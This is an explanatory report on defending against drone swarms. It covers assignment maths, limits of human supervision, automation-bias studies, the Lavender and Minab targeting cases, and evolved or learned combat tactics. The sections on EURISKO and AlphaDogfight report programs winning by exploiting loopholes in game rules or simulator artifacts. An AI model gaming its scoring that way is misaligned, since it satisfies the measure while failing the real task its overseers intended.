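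Checking whether a shot has hit before firing again saves interceptors. If each shot has an even chance of hitting, firing two together stops a drone 75 per cent of the time and uses two interceptors. Firing the second only if the first misses succeeds equally often but uses one and a half interceptors on average. The drone must be far enough away to leave time for the second shot. Waiting for results also makes planning harder, because one shot at each of ten drones can produce 1,024 patterns of hits and misses, and a complete plan needs a response to every one.

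When drones attack in successive waves, the defender's best choice depends on a forecast of what the enemy will do, which radar can't provide and a faster computer doesn't improve. Suppose a defender has one interceptor that never misses, and a drone that would do 4 units of damage is approaching. If there is an even chance that a drone that would do 10 units will follow, holding fire prevents 5 units of damage on average, and firing now prevents 4. If the chance is only 30 per cent, holding fire prevents only 3 on average, so firing now is better.

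Decoys create the same difficulty with Vⱼ. A drone that would do 10 units of damage if real, but has a 70 per cent chance of being an empty shell, is worth 3 in the formula. The calculation is easy once someone has estimated the 70 per cent, but an enemy who understands how defenders make that estimate will build decoys to mislead them.

An enemy who adapts can make every fixed plan a bad one. Suppose a defender can protect only one of two sites, worth 10 and 8, and the attacker will strike one of them. Once the attacker notices which site is always protected, he can strike the other, so the defender loses 8 by always protecting the more valuable site and 10 by always protecting the less valuable one. The defender does best by choosing at random, protecting the more valuable site five times in nine, which holds the average loss to about 4.4 whichever site the attacker strikes. The best tactic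 here is a set of probabilities, and computing them requires knowing the attacker's options and goals.

Physical detail can also make the problem much slower to solve. Shin, Lee and Choi (2019), in *Weapon-Target Assignment Problem with Interference Constraints using Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, added the realistic requirement that interceptors must not collide or mistake one another for targets. Their program solved a case with 12 threats in 2.4 seconds without this requirement, but took more than eight hours with it. A different formulation might be much faster, but the result shows that record times for the textbook problem are a poor guide to how long a version with one extra condition will take.

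### When nobody sees the whole attack

All these calculations also assume a single planner with all the information. Defending vehicles spread along a coast may each detect only some of the threats, and jamming may stop them from sharing what they detect. The attacking swarm has the same problem when its own links fail.

*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013; journal version 2002) proves how hard it is to plan for a group of agents that share one goal and act over a limited number of steps in a world where chance plays a part. Fast planning methods exist for one agent that always sees the full situation, but probably not for one with an incomplete view. For two or more agents, each with its own incomplete view, a fast general method is impossible. This result doesn't depend on an unproven assumption, unlike the belief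 that NP-complete problems have no fast method. The time needed in the worst case is probably doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.

The number of possible plans grows quickly even for two unarmed patrol boats that can't communicate. At each step, a boat's sensor reads "clear" or "contact", and the boat stays or moves. A plan for one boat must name an action for every sequence of readings. With up to three readings, there are 14 sequences and 2¹⁴, or 16,384, plans. With up to five, there are 62 sequences and about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ plans. Because the two boats' plans have to fit together, the planner must consider about 2 × 10³⁷ pairs of plans.

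The proof uses a puzzle in which two agents each learn one position on a huge grid and must name a tile to lay there, without knowing the other's position. They fail if the two tiles could not both belong to one properly matched floor. To be sure of succeeding, they must agree beforehand on a design for the whole floor, and finding one is known to be extremely hard. Separated vehicles face a similar problem, because each must act in a way that fits whatever the others may be seeing.

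This too is a worst-case result about finding the best joint plan, so a group may still find a decent one. The patrol boats that kept moving to the midpoint between their neighbours spread out well along their line without computing a best joint plan. Mammadov and colleagues propose a similar approach to assignment. Each defender calculates how much its own shot would add to the current plan and announces that figure as a bid. Neighbours pass the bids on, and the group settles conflicts and repeats the process. In simulations, this decentralised greedy method did better than two earlier distributed methods. It assumes that all defenders share one list of threats and their values, so they can't disagree about whether two radar contacts are the same drone.

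### From "people can't find the best plan" to "people must go"

Even if people can't find the best defence against a swarm, militaries don't necessarily have to take them out of the decision. That would follow only if nothing short of the best plan were acceptable, and this standard would rule out computers too. They can't be relied on to find the best plan when information is hidden, vehicles are separated and the enemy adapts. The choice should depend on how good the available plans are, whoever or whatever produces them.

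A good plan can be found long before anyone can prove that it is the best. In the study by Shin and colleagues, the program found its solution for six threats in under 100 seconds, then took about three hours to prove that no better one existed. A defender does not need that proof. People's rules of thumb can also work better than the crudest greedy rule. In the first example, an officer who has learned to give the specialised interceptor the one job it suits, and to keep the versatile one for the rest, would send B north and A south and get the full 14.4.

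Precision also matters less when the inputs are guesses. Suppose A's real chance against the southern drone is 0.2 instead of 0.8, perhaps because of the weather. The optimised plan then prevents 8 + 1.6 = 9.6 units of damage, slightly less than the greedy plan's 9.8. One wrong estimate has cancelled the whole benefit of optimising, so a gap of a thousandth of one per cent between two methods means little outside a test.

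There are good objections to this. The difference between 8.2 and 3.6 units of damage is too large to ignore when a single drone getting through would be a catastrophe. Rules of thumb that work against three threats may fail against thirty, and an enemy can learn to exploit a predictable rule. A computer can produce a near-optimal static plan in a fraction of a second, so it would be odd to make an officer work one out by hand. Researchers have also tried learned methods. Autenrieb and Ostermann, for example, had a large language model assign the interceptors.

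All of that supports giving the calculation to a machine, but it leaves open who decides what to calculate and whether to act on the answer. People choose Vⱼ, which determines whether a hospital counts for more than a fuel depot. They also choose what "best" means, because the mathematics can find the best plan for a given aim but doesn't determine which aim to pursue. If two drones are worth 10 and 1, and each of two interceptors has an even chance of stopping either, the standard formula assigns both interceptors to the drone worth 10. Norkin adds a limit on the risk that any particular threat gets through. If that limit is 60 per cent, each drone gets one interceptor, although the expected damage is higher. Norkin also considers maximising the chance of stopping every threat, which gives the same split here.

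The standard formula also has no term for shooting down something that was never a threat. If software has listed a rescue helicopter as a drone worth 10, the formula's best plan will assign interceptors to it. A person who can't tell whether the plan is optimal may still see that it targets a helicopter. One approval could cover the whole plan, so keeping a person in the loop doesn't require twenty separate calculations, but that person does need enough time to check the targets.

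The better argument for removing people from the decision is therefore that they may have too little time and too much to do. The drones may have moved, or arrived, before anyone has understood and approved the plan. Whether that is true depends on how fast people can judge what is on the screen and how much warning they get, and the complexity proofs are irrelevant to both.

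## How much can a human decide in a fast engagement?

A drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 5 kilometres in 100 seconds. If radar detects forty such drones at that distance, all heading for the same power station, an operator who has to approve each shot separately has 2.5 seconds per drone.

| Detected at | Speed | Number of threats | Time until arrival | Time per threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
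| 5 km | 50 m/s | 40 | 100 s | 2.5 s |
| 5 km | 50 m/s | 4 | 100 s | 25 s |
| 20 km | 50 m/s | 40 | 400 s | 10 s |
| 5 km | 100 m/s | 40 | 50 s | 1.25 s |
| 1 km | 50 m/s | 40 | 20 s | 0.5 s |
| 15 km | 300 m/s | 1 | 50 s | 50 s |

Even these figures overstate the time available, because they assume the operator can keep deciding until the drones arrive. Suppose an interceptor needs 20 seconds to reach a drone and has to stop it at least a kilometre from the power station. The drones cover that last kilometre in 20 seconds, so the operator has to finish deciding 40 seconds before they would arrive. That leaves 60 seconds, or 1.5 seconds per drone.

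Extra operators help when there are many drones, but not when the radar detects them late. Four operators sharing the forty drones would have 6 seconds per drone. But if the radar first picks up a drone at 1 kilometre, it is already too late to launch, however many operators there are. People can then control the engagement only through operating limits they set before the drone appears.

Dividing the time by the number of drones also assumes that the operator judges them one at a time. An operator could instead spend the whole minute looking at the group and approve all 40 shots together. Or software could mark 36 drones as clear cases and four as doubtful, which would give the operator 15 seconds for each doubtful one. This works only if the software marks the cases it is likely to get wrong as doubtful. If it marked a rescue helicopter as a clear case, the helicopter would be among the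 36 targets that nobody examines.

Many attacks leave people plenty of time to decide. If forty drones arrive one a minute, the operator has a minute to decide on each. People attacking a fixed target, such as a bridge, can take days to check what it is and who is nearby. If they take only seconds, they or their commanders have chosen that pace.

### How many vehicles can one person supervise?

An operator may also have to look after friendly vehicles for hours. Engineers estimate how many one person can handle with a measure called fan-out, for which Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, give a simple formula:

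fan-out = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person needs to get it working well again. If a survey drone can fly alone for 60 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, fan-out, the number of drones one operator can run, is 60 ÷ 10 + 1 = 7. By the time the operator has attended to the other six, the first drone needs attention again. For one person to run forty drones that need 10 seconds each, every drone would have to fly alone for six and a half minutes.

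The result is usually too high. Olsen and Goodrich point out that interaction takes more effort as robots are added, because the operator has to remember what each was doing. If each interaction takes 15 seconds instead of 10, the operator can manage five drones rather than seven. People also check on robots sooner than they need to. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) separates the time a robot can work alone from the time its operator believes it can, and reports that the two most common fan-out models overestimate what people achieve. An operator who doesn't trust the survey drone alone for more than 30 seconds will manage four, even though the drone could fly alone for 60.

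Swarms pose a more basic problem because their vehicles don't act independently. *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2014) describes the formula as an upper bound for independent, identical vehicles, and Crandall and Cummings (2007) also assume independent tasks in their work on human-robot teams. In a swarm, one fault can change what every vehicle is doing, as when the patrol boats spread out again after losing one. Jamming can make every vehicle need help at the same moment. If seven drones then need 10 seconds of help each, the last waits a minute for its turn. The formula doesn't account for this wait because it spreads requests evenly over time.

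Dependence among the robots can also make the operator's job easier. "Spread out along this line" is one instruction whether there are three boats or thirty, because the boats set their own positions. Fan-out counts the robots a person attends to individually, so it is a poor measure for someone who directs the group as a whole.

### One commander and a hundred robots

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, tested that kind of command in a programme called OFFSET, which held six field exercises at army training sites built to look like towns. In the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, one team deployed a mixed swarm of more than 100 ground and air vehicles. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) measured the workload of that team's two swarm commanders. They worked in shifts, each directing the swarm alone while wearing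 a virtual-reality headset.

The commanders chose a task, such as surveying the outside of a building, and could leave software to pick nearby vehicles with the right cameras. Each vehicle then planned its own route, without a commander steering it. *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (engineers.scot, 2024) reports that Adams compared this with a quarterback calling a play. It adds that the commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every ten minutes. An algorithm also estimated workload continuously from measurements of mental, physical, speech and listening effort, and from a model of visual effort.

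The algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in 3.2 per cent of 12,181 usable estimates, or about 390 of them. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can deploy such a swarm, but they also write that the estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold. This suggests many short overloads, which look harmless when averaged over a whole shift. In a 100-second engagement, a short overload could take up most of the time available.

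There are other reasons to be careful with the result. It comes from two trained commanders, and the researchers' institutions had helped build the system. Printed tags stood in for civilians, enemies and explosive devices, so the vehicles could identify them by reading a code with a camera. The exercise therefore showed that one person can give tasks to a hundred vehicles, but it didn't test whether that person can judge a hundred possible targets.

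Whether one person can be said to control a swarm depends on how the team divides its work. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team with five human roles. The swarm commander set objectives and changed the plan but did not command the swarm directly. An operator turned the plan into instructions, and others looked after the vehicles' condition and the work in the field.

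*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (Hunt, Landowska and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of changes in swarm size, as happens when vehicles fail or join. In an online experiment, 34 people watched a series of seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colours. In each clip one drone vanished, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the effort from 1 to 7.

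Adding or removing two or four drones had little effect on accuracy, but people tended to find the task harder after a small drop in numbers than if the number had been the same all along. They made more mistakes when the swarm grew by eight or more, and fewer when it shrank by that much. Hunt and colleagues had predicted that these larger changes would affect perceived workload more, but the differences in workload disappeared. They interpret this as a mental "reset", which the experiment doesn't show directly. They also acknowledge that software could do most of this monitoring. The drop in accuracy is still a reason for caution about having one supervisor take on sudden reinforcements.

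### Approving without deciding

Even with enough time and a manageable number of vehicles, an operator may decide very little. On 16 September 2026 the Ukrainian AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a hearing of the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US Congress that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". She argued that the person who presses it often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system's recommendation (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

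Failures in air defence show that people can go wrong both by trusting a machine and by not trusting it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18 in separate incidents, killing three airmen in total. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes the accidents partly to failures in the system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification equipment, and partly to the units' established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. The crews could formally have stopped the shots, but their organisation had taught them to accept the machine's output by default.

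In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified an airliner and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this. That slightly oversimplifies what happened. The US Navy's inquiry found that the system's data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. People still had to work out from the data what the aircraft was. On either account, the crew had good information from the machine and replaced it with their own wrong judgement. They were facing one aircraft, and about seven minutes passed between its take-off and the missile launch, so the calculation at the start of this section would not have predicted a disaster.

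The Patriot crews trusted their system too much and the Vincennes crew trusted theirs too little, so telling operators to be more sceptical of the computer is poor general advice. Operators have to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and that is hard to learn in the middle of an attack.

### Two experiments on trusting the machine

Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, as happened with the Patriot. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. Horowitz and Kahn tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, participants saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then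 offered an opinion, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate was 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25 per cent among those with a little more, and 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. People also switched more often when the pictures were harder, and less often if they had done well when practising.

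But switching is a good use of advice when it replaces a wrong answer with a correct one. The participants also had good reason to want help. During practice, with no time limit and nothing hiding the aircraft, they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5, where guessing would average 2.5. People who do barely better than chance are not obviously biased for listening to an adviser that has supposedly been tested extensively.

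Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring actual errors. In May 2025 they gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the results with those of 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They looked only at the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. Of the rounds counted, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the public followed wrong advice in 9.0 per cent and the cadets in 3.9 per cent. After adjusting for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, they estimated that when the advice was wrong, the public had an 18.2 per cent chance of following it and the cadets an 8.3 per cent chance.

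Cadets switched almost twice as often when the instructions said the adviser had been extensively tested, while the description made little difference to the matched members of the public.

Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of the rounds, and from this Kahn and colleagues conclude that aversion is far more common than automation bias. That rejection rate is probably too high. The 702 people each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in about 45 per cent of them, so there should have been about 1,580 rounds with advice in total. The comparison uses 1,592, so it seems to include rounds in which the AI's advice matched the person's first answer. People who were right and kept their answer in those rounds would count as having rejected correct advice. The figures for automation bias may be too low for a similar reason, since a person who had already made the same mistake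 as the AI could not switch to its answer.

The experiment also measures only one of the two ways automation bias can do harm, which is by leading people to act on bad advice. That is the danger for a human in the loop. A human on the loop may fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm, and Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure such omissions. This is the more important gap for a fast defence against drones, which may leave people time only to supervise.

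### Lavender

The best-known claim about hasty approvals concerns Lavender, software that Israel's army has used in Gaza to search for suspected militants. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that early in the war an officer might spend about twenty seconds on a person Lavender had marked before authorising a strike. The officers said the main check was whether the target was a man. The army replied that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants, and that analysts had to examine each target independently.

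Kahn and colleagues, relying on a later Washington Post investigation, think the reports that people had only seconds to check a target were probably incorrect. In their view, the army's use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before accepting a target. The public evidence doesn't settle how long a typical check took.

If the officers' account is right, the length of the check was only part of the problem. Confirming that a target is male will catch a woman listed by mistake, but it can't catch a man who has nothing to do with any armed group, however long the check takes. If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important decision came earlier, when commanders settled how certain they needed to be. If they accept a list that is 90% correct, 100 of every 1,000 people on it are there by mistake, and officers who don't look for the right evidence will approve those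 100 as readily as the rest.

### What is known about Minab

On 28 February 2026, in the first hours of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian authorities said at least 168 people were killed, a figure that was unverified when The National published *US Democrats demand answers to Iran primary school bombing* (2026) in March. Anadolu's *US lawmakers press CENTCOM chief on deadly Iran school strike* later reported about 175 deaths, also citing Iranian officials.

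The school was next to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. According to a New York Times report relayed in Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026), Pentagon investigators preliminarily concluded that American forces had hit the school through a targeting mistake, and the building had once been part of the base. At a congressional hearing in May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, declined to accept responsibility while a fuller investigation was under way. Lawmakers were still demanding its findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

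Nobody has shown publicly that AI helped to choose the school. Cooper confirmed in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift data, and Kahn and colleagues cite a report that his forces used the Maven Smart System extensively in the war. Maven combines intelligence and helps to identify targets, but its use in the war doesn't show that it identified this school. More than 120 House Democrats asked whether it had and, if so, whether a person had checked. Mehr News Agency's *US senator wants clarity on AI role in US-Israel war on Iran* quotes a senator who saw "no reason to believe" that AI had been involved in targeting but wanted to know for a fact.

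An old map entry that still shows a school as part of a base could mislead a human analyst as easily as a computer, but software can increase the number of such entries that reach someone for approval in a day. Before the war with Iran, about twenty people in an American army corps used Maven to match the targeting performance of a unit that had needed more than 2,000 staff in Iraq. During the war, the system reportedly brought information to senior commanders in minutes rather than the hours or days it had once taken. A school doesn't force a decision within seconds as an incoming weapon can, so if the people who approved this strike were short of time, it was because of the pace of the campaign.

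### Checks, training and delay

Training has the most direct experimental support, though the evidence is still weak. The cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public, but they also scored higher in practice (77 per cent against the public's 52), took the test three years later, when AI was more familiar, and had chosen a military career. Only 236 of the 529 cadets invited completed the survey. People weren't randomly assigned to training, so the gap may come from who the cadets are. The aircraft test also involved no danger, so a good score doesn't show how someone would behave under attack.

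Training operators can't fix a bad procedure. Kahn and colleagues note that if standing orders tell people to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organisation. Practice in the Patriot units favoured the automated settings, so a sceptical operator would have had to go against routine within seconds.

On forced checks, Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, which found that the most effective designs make people think critically about a recommendation and verify it independently. Adding an explanation is less reliable, because explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A check also has to use different information from the recommendation, because an officer who opens the same outdated file that the software used will find that it confirms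 the target.

Both aircraft experiments included this kind of check, because participants had to answer before seeing the advice. Many real systems show the recommendation first. The experiments didn't measure how much answering first protects people from automation bias, because no group saw the advice first. Participants probably showed less of that bias than they would have if the screen had started by showing "hostile".

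Better software will not remove the need for checks, and may make people worse at them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varied. If a system is wrong once in 1,000 recommendations, an operator can work for months without seeing a mistake and may have stopped looking by the time one comes. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) reports that Central Command responded to Minab by tightening its targeting procedures and expanding the use of AI to verify intelligence. The AI could catch outdated records if it compares them with fresh images, but someone would still have to keep checking the AI.

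Neither experiment tested a slower interface, such as a button that stays locked until the operator has looked at the evidence, and one could work only where there is enough time. With forty drones, a compulsory 5-second pause before each approval would add up to 200 seconds, twice as long as the drones need to arrive. If the operator has 60 seconds and a proper check takes 20, they can check three drones, and people have to decide beforehand what the system may do about the other 37. When the target is a building, there is usually time to pause for an hour. If outdated information did lead to the strike on Minab, the attackers needed to check a recent picture of the site, and there is time to get one when the target is fixed.

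## How are tactics evolved or learned, and how well do they work?

If an operator has time to check only three of 40 drones, the other 37 have to follow some rule. Engineers can write that rule or have a computer try many rules in simulation and keep the ones that score well. The two main ways of doing the latter are evolutionary search and reinforcement learning.

A small problem shows how both work. A defender has one interceptor, which never misses. Three drones arrive one after another, and each would do between 1 and 10 units of damage, with every whole number equally likely. The defender finds out how much damage a drone would do only when it arrives, and must then fire or hold. Always firing at the first drone prevents 5.5 units on average. Waiting for a more damaging drone can prevent more, but a defender who holds too long is left with the last drone, however little damage it would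 do.

### Evolutionary search

An engineer first decides what form a rule may take, which here is a pair of numbers. The pair (8, 6) means "fire at the first drone if that drone would do at least 8 units of damage, at the second if it would do at least 6, and otherwise at the third". The computer generates a few pairs at random, runs each through many simulated attacks and records the average damage prevented. It discards the worst pairs, makes new ones by altering or combining the best, and scores those too.

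| Round | Rule | Where it came from | Damage prevented, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (9, 5) | Random | 7.26 |
| 1 | (5, 9) | Random | 7.02 |
| 1 | (3, 3) | Random | 6.46 |
| 1 | (2, 8) | Random | 6.06 |
| 2 | (5, 5) | Half of (5, 9), half of (9, 5) | 7.18 |
| 2 | (8, 5) | (9, 5) with one number changed | 7.39 |
| 3 | (7, 5) | (8, 5) with one number changed | 7.42 |
| 3 | (8, 6) | (8, 5) with one number changed | 7.43 |
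| 4 | (7, 6) | Half of (7, 5), half of (8, 6) | 7.45 |

The last rule is the best possible one. The search found it without a person or a program working out why 7 and 6 are the right numbers. There are only a hundred possible pairs, so a computer could just as well have checked them all. Evolutionary search is more useful when there are too many rules to check.

The averages in the table are exact, whereas a simulation only gives estimates. With 100 simulated attacks per rule, chance typically shifts the average by about 0.2 units, which is more than the differences among the last four rules. Distinguishing those rules takes thousands of simulated attacks, which is one reason such searches need so much computing.

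### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the computer adjusts a single policy a little at a time. For this problem, the policy can be a list of probabilities of firing, one for each of the twenty situations in which the defender has a choice (the first or second drone, each with ten possible sizes). At the start, the defender fires half the time in every situation and prevents 5.5 units on average.

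Suppose the first drone is a 4 and the policy fires. That prevents 4 units, which is below average, so the algorithm slightly lowers the probability of firing at a 4 that comes first. In another attack, the policy holds fire on the 4 and then fires at a 9, which is well above average, so the algorithm makes both choices more likely.

Luck can mislead the algorithm. If the policy holds at the 4 and then wastes the interceptor on a 2, the algorithm makes holding less likely, even though holding was right. These accidents average out over many attacks. Firing at the 4 always prevents 4 units, while holding prevents 6.75 on average once the policy chooses well at the second drone. The probability of holding therefore rises towards 1, and the policy ends up behaving like the rule (7, 6).

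Evolutionary search scores each policy only as a whole, whereas reinforcement learning also uses the record of which action the policy took in each situation. Larger problems have too many situations to list, so a neural network calculates the probability of each action from the sensor data. An adjustment made for one situation then also changes what the policy does in similar ones. This lets the policy respond to situations that never came up in training, though the response isn't guaranteed to be good.

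### An opponent that also learns

In the example, the drones come at random, whatever the defender does. A real enemy might notice that the defender always fires at a first drone of 7 or more, and send a 7 followed by two 10s. Training against a fixed opponent produces tactics that suit that opponent but may not work against others.

Self-play is meant to fix this by training both sides against each other, but they can end up cycling through the same tactics. For example, the defender described earlier can protect only one of two sites, worth 10 and 8. If the defender learns to protect the first, the attacker learns to strike the second. The defender then moves to the second, and the attacker goes back to the first. Each new version beats the opponent it trained against, but neither side gets better overall.

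It helps to train against all the opponent's past choices instead of just the latest. In 1951 the mathematician Julia Robinson proved that in a two-player game where one side's loss is the other's gain, if each player keeps choosing the best reply to the other's whole record, the frequencies of their choices approach the best mixture. For this defender, that means protecting the more valuable site five times in nine. In bigger games, engineers train policies against a "league" of earlier and deliberately varied opponents. A policy that beats every opponent in the league may still lose to a tactic that none of them uses.

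### What people still choose

People build the simulator, define the score, decide which actions the policy may take and choose when to stop training. These choices can determine which tactic the policy learns.

Demir and Ure (2022), in *A Scalable Reinforcement Learning Approach for Attack Allocation*, trained a policy to direct one simulated swarm against another. When the score rewarded only the quick elimination of the attackers, the policy split the defenders up to deal with two waves at once. When Demir and Ure added a bonus for outnumbering the enemy, the policy kept the defenders together against the same attack and took the waves one after the other. The policy learned both tactics without anyone writing them, but Demir and Ure deliberately produced the second by changing the score.

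The actions a policy is allowed to take also affect how fast it learns. In *Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense*, Palmas (2025) trained a policy to decide which drone each of four guns should aim at. When he barred it from choosing drones that were already down or had already struck, it learned about ten times faster. He also chose to stop training after 80 million simulated steps.

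### EURISKO's fleets

The American computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national war-game tournament in 1981 and 1982 with fleets designed by his program EURISKO. In the game, Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron, players spend a trillion imaginary credits on futuristic warships under more than a hundred pages of rules. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat counts about 50 features per ship with around ten options each, which makes roughly 10⁵⁰ possible designs for a single ship.

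Lenat gave EURISKO a sensible fleet of twenty large ships. The program altered it, simulated battles between the variants and kept the winners. It also turned patterns among the winners into new design rules, such as "smaller ships are better", which guided later changes. When three fleets beat one another in a circle, it kept all of them but rated them lower. The process took 1,300 hours of computing. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* puts the number of battles at about 10,000.

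EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured with many small weapons. Most other players brought about twenty big ships, which the game's designers had also found to be best using their own computer model. In a typical first exchange of fire, EURISKO's fleet lost 15 ships and sank 5, leaving it with 81 against 15. The organisers then changed the rules, and in 1982 EURISKO won with a fast, unarmoured fleet.

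The opponents were good by the standards of the game, but few people had explored it in depth. Experienced players jeered at the designs, so the designs were new to most of them, though the runner-up in 1981 had a similar but less extreme fleet.

Lenat wrote that EURISKO had found loopholes in the game's rules and that little of what it found would apply to real navies. For example, a crew hit reduced a ship's crew to the next lower power of ten. EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first crew hit left 100 and made no difference. Most of the battles were also tactically trivial because the fleets' designs decided them. EURISKO's results are therefore better evidence about fleet design than about tactics.

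The win was also partly Lenat's. After every twelve hours or so of computing, he went through the results, deleted design rules he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. He gave himself 60 per cent of the credit and EURISKO 40 per cent. A contributor to *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a discussion on the web forum LessWrong, thinks that even 40 per cent is probably too generous to the program, because Lenat was promoting his software. This is a guess about his motives, and Lenat did credit the program with all the innovative designs. On either view, Lenat had a program's help in the tournaments, and most of his opponents did not.

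### ALPHA

ALPHA, which the American company Psibernetix developed with the US Air Force Research Laboratory, controls groups of simulated fighter jets. Its rules use fuzzy logic, in which a condition such as "the threat is far away" can be partly true. An evolutionary search adjusts both the rules and the meaning of terms like "far away". *Genetic Fuzzy based Artificial Intelligence for Unmanned Combat Aerial Vehicle Control* (Ernest and Cohen, 2016) explains that the score guiding this search subtracts points for danger to ALPHA's own aircraft, so a narrow win counts for less than a safe one. ALPHA trained first against an older Air Force program and then against fixed versions of itself.

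Gene Lee, a retired Air Force colonel and air-combat instructor, easily beat the older program. Against the mature version of ALPHA, he never shot down an aircraft, and ALPHA shot him down every time after a long fight.

The paper doesn't give the number of fights. In the mission it analyses, ALPHA had four jets against two, although the two had longer-range missiles and the support of a radar aircraft. The company had built a simple interface for human players, which it says gave them "modest" control over two aircraft. If Lee used it, the limited control also put him at a disadvantage.

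A bigger problem is that Lee helped improve ALPHA and is one of the paper's authors. The first generation often suffered heavy losses against a copy of itself. Lee and the company then worked out tactics to make up for its weaknesses, and the version that beat him used those tactics. So we can't tell how much of its success came from evolution and how much from Lee's experience as an officer. The first tactic the paper presents is a pincer movement, which commanders have used since antiquity.

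### AlphaDogfight

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes a DARPA competition to see whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres. Eight teams took part. In the final on 20 August 2020, the agent of a small company, Heron Systems, won all five simulated dogfights against an F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger, who had not helped to develop the agent. He had more than 2,000 hours in the aircraft and had completed the instructor course at the Air Force's weapons school. He never fired a shot, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Machine beats man in air combat simulations*.

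Heron's agent learned by reinforcement over about five weeks and at least four billion training examples. Aviation Week's *DARPA: AI’s Dogfighting Win Shows Potential For Teaming With Humans* describes Heron's league of 102 agents, which had different scores, neural networks and ways of controlling the aircraft. Heron's lead developer said the league made the agent robust against any opponent, including the human.

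The contest favoured the agent in several ways. It always had exact data on the position and movement of both aircraft, while Banger had to judge them through a virtual-reality headset. The simulator counted damage whenever one aircraft kept a narrow cone pointed at the other, so neither side had to time a shot. This rewarded the very precise steering that the agent's exact data made possible. The simulation also lacked the rule that pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart, and Banger said his habits made him reluctant to fly as close as the agent did.

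Heron's agent was at a disadvantage because it could not learn during the event, while Banger could. He tried a new approach in the last fight but still lost. If the two had been evenly matched, the agent would have had a 1 in 32 chance of winning all five fights, so the result is probably not luck, but it comes from one pilot on one day in one simulator. DARPA's programme manager, Dan Javorsek, said the agent might have been exploiting "some weird digital artifact" in the simulation, according to The Next Web's *An AI just embarrassed the US Air Force in a virtual dogfight* (2020). In DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020), he limits his praise to "this limited environment".

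Heron's agent won by attacking head-on. The Georgia Tech Research Institute, which had also entered an agent, describes this as difficult and not typical of fighter pilots, and notes that pilots don't usually train in virtual reality. But pilots already knew about head-on shots, which their training rules restrict for safety. The agent had the precision to make the shot work and no habit of avoiding it.

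### From the simulator to the air

DARPA's next programme put learned policies into a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board. It made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, and in the last month of testing it flew dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. We don't know who won. The new programme manager, Ryan Hefron, declined to say and explained that the purpose was to show that such agents could be tested safely (Defense One, 2024).

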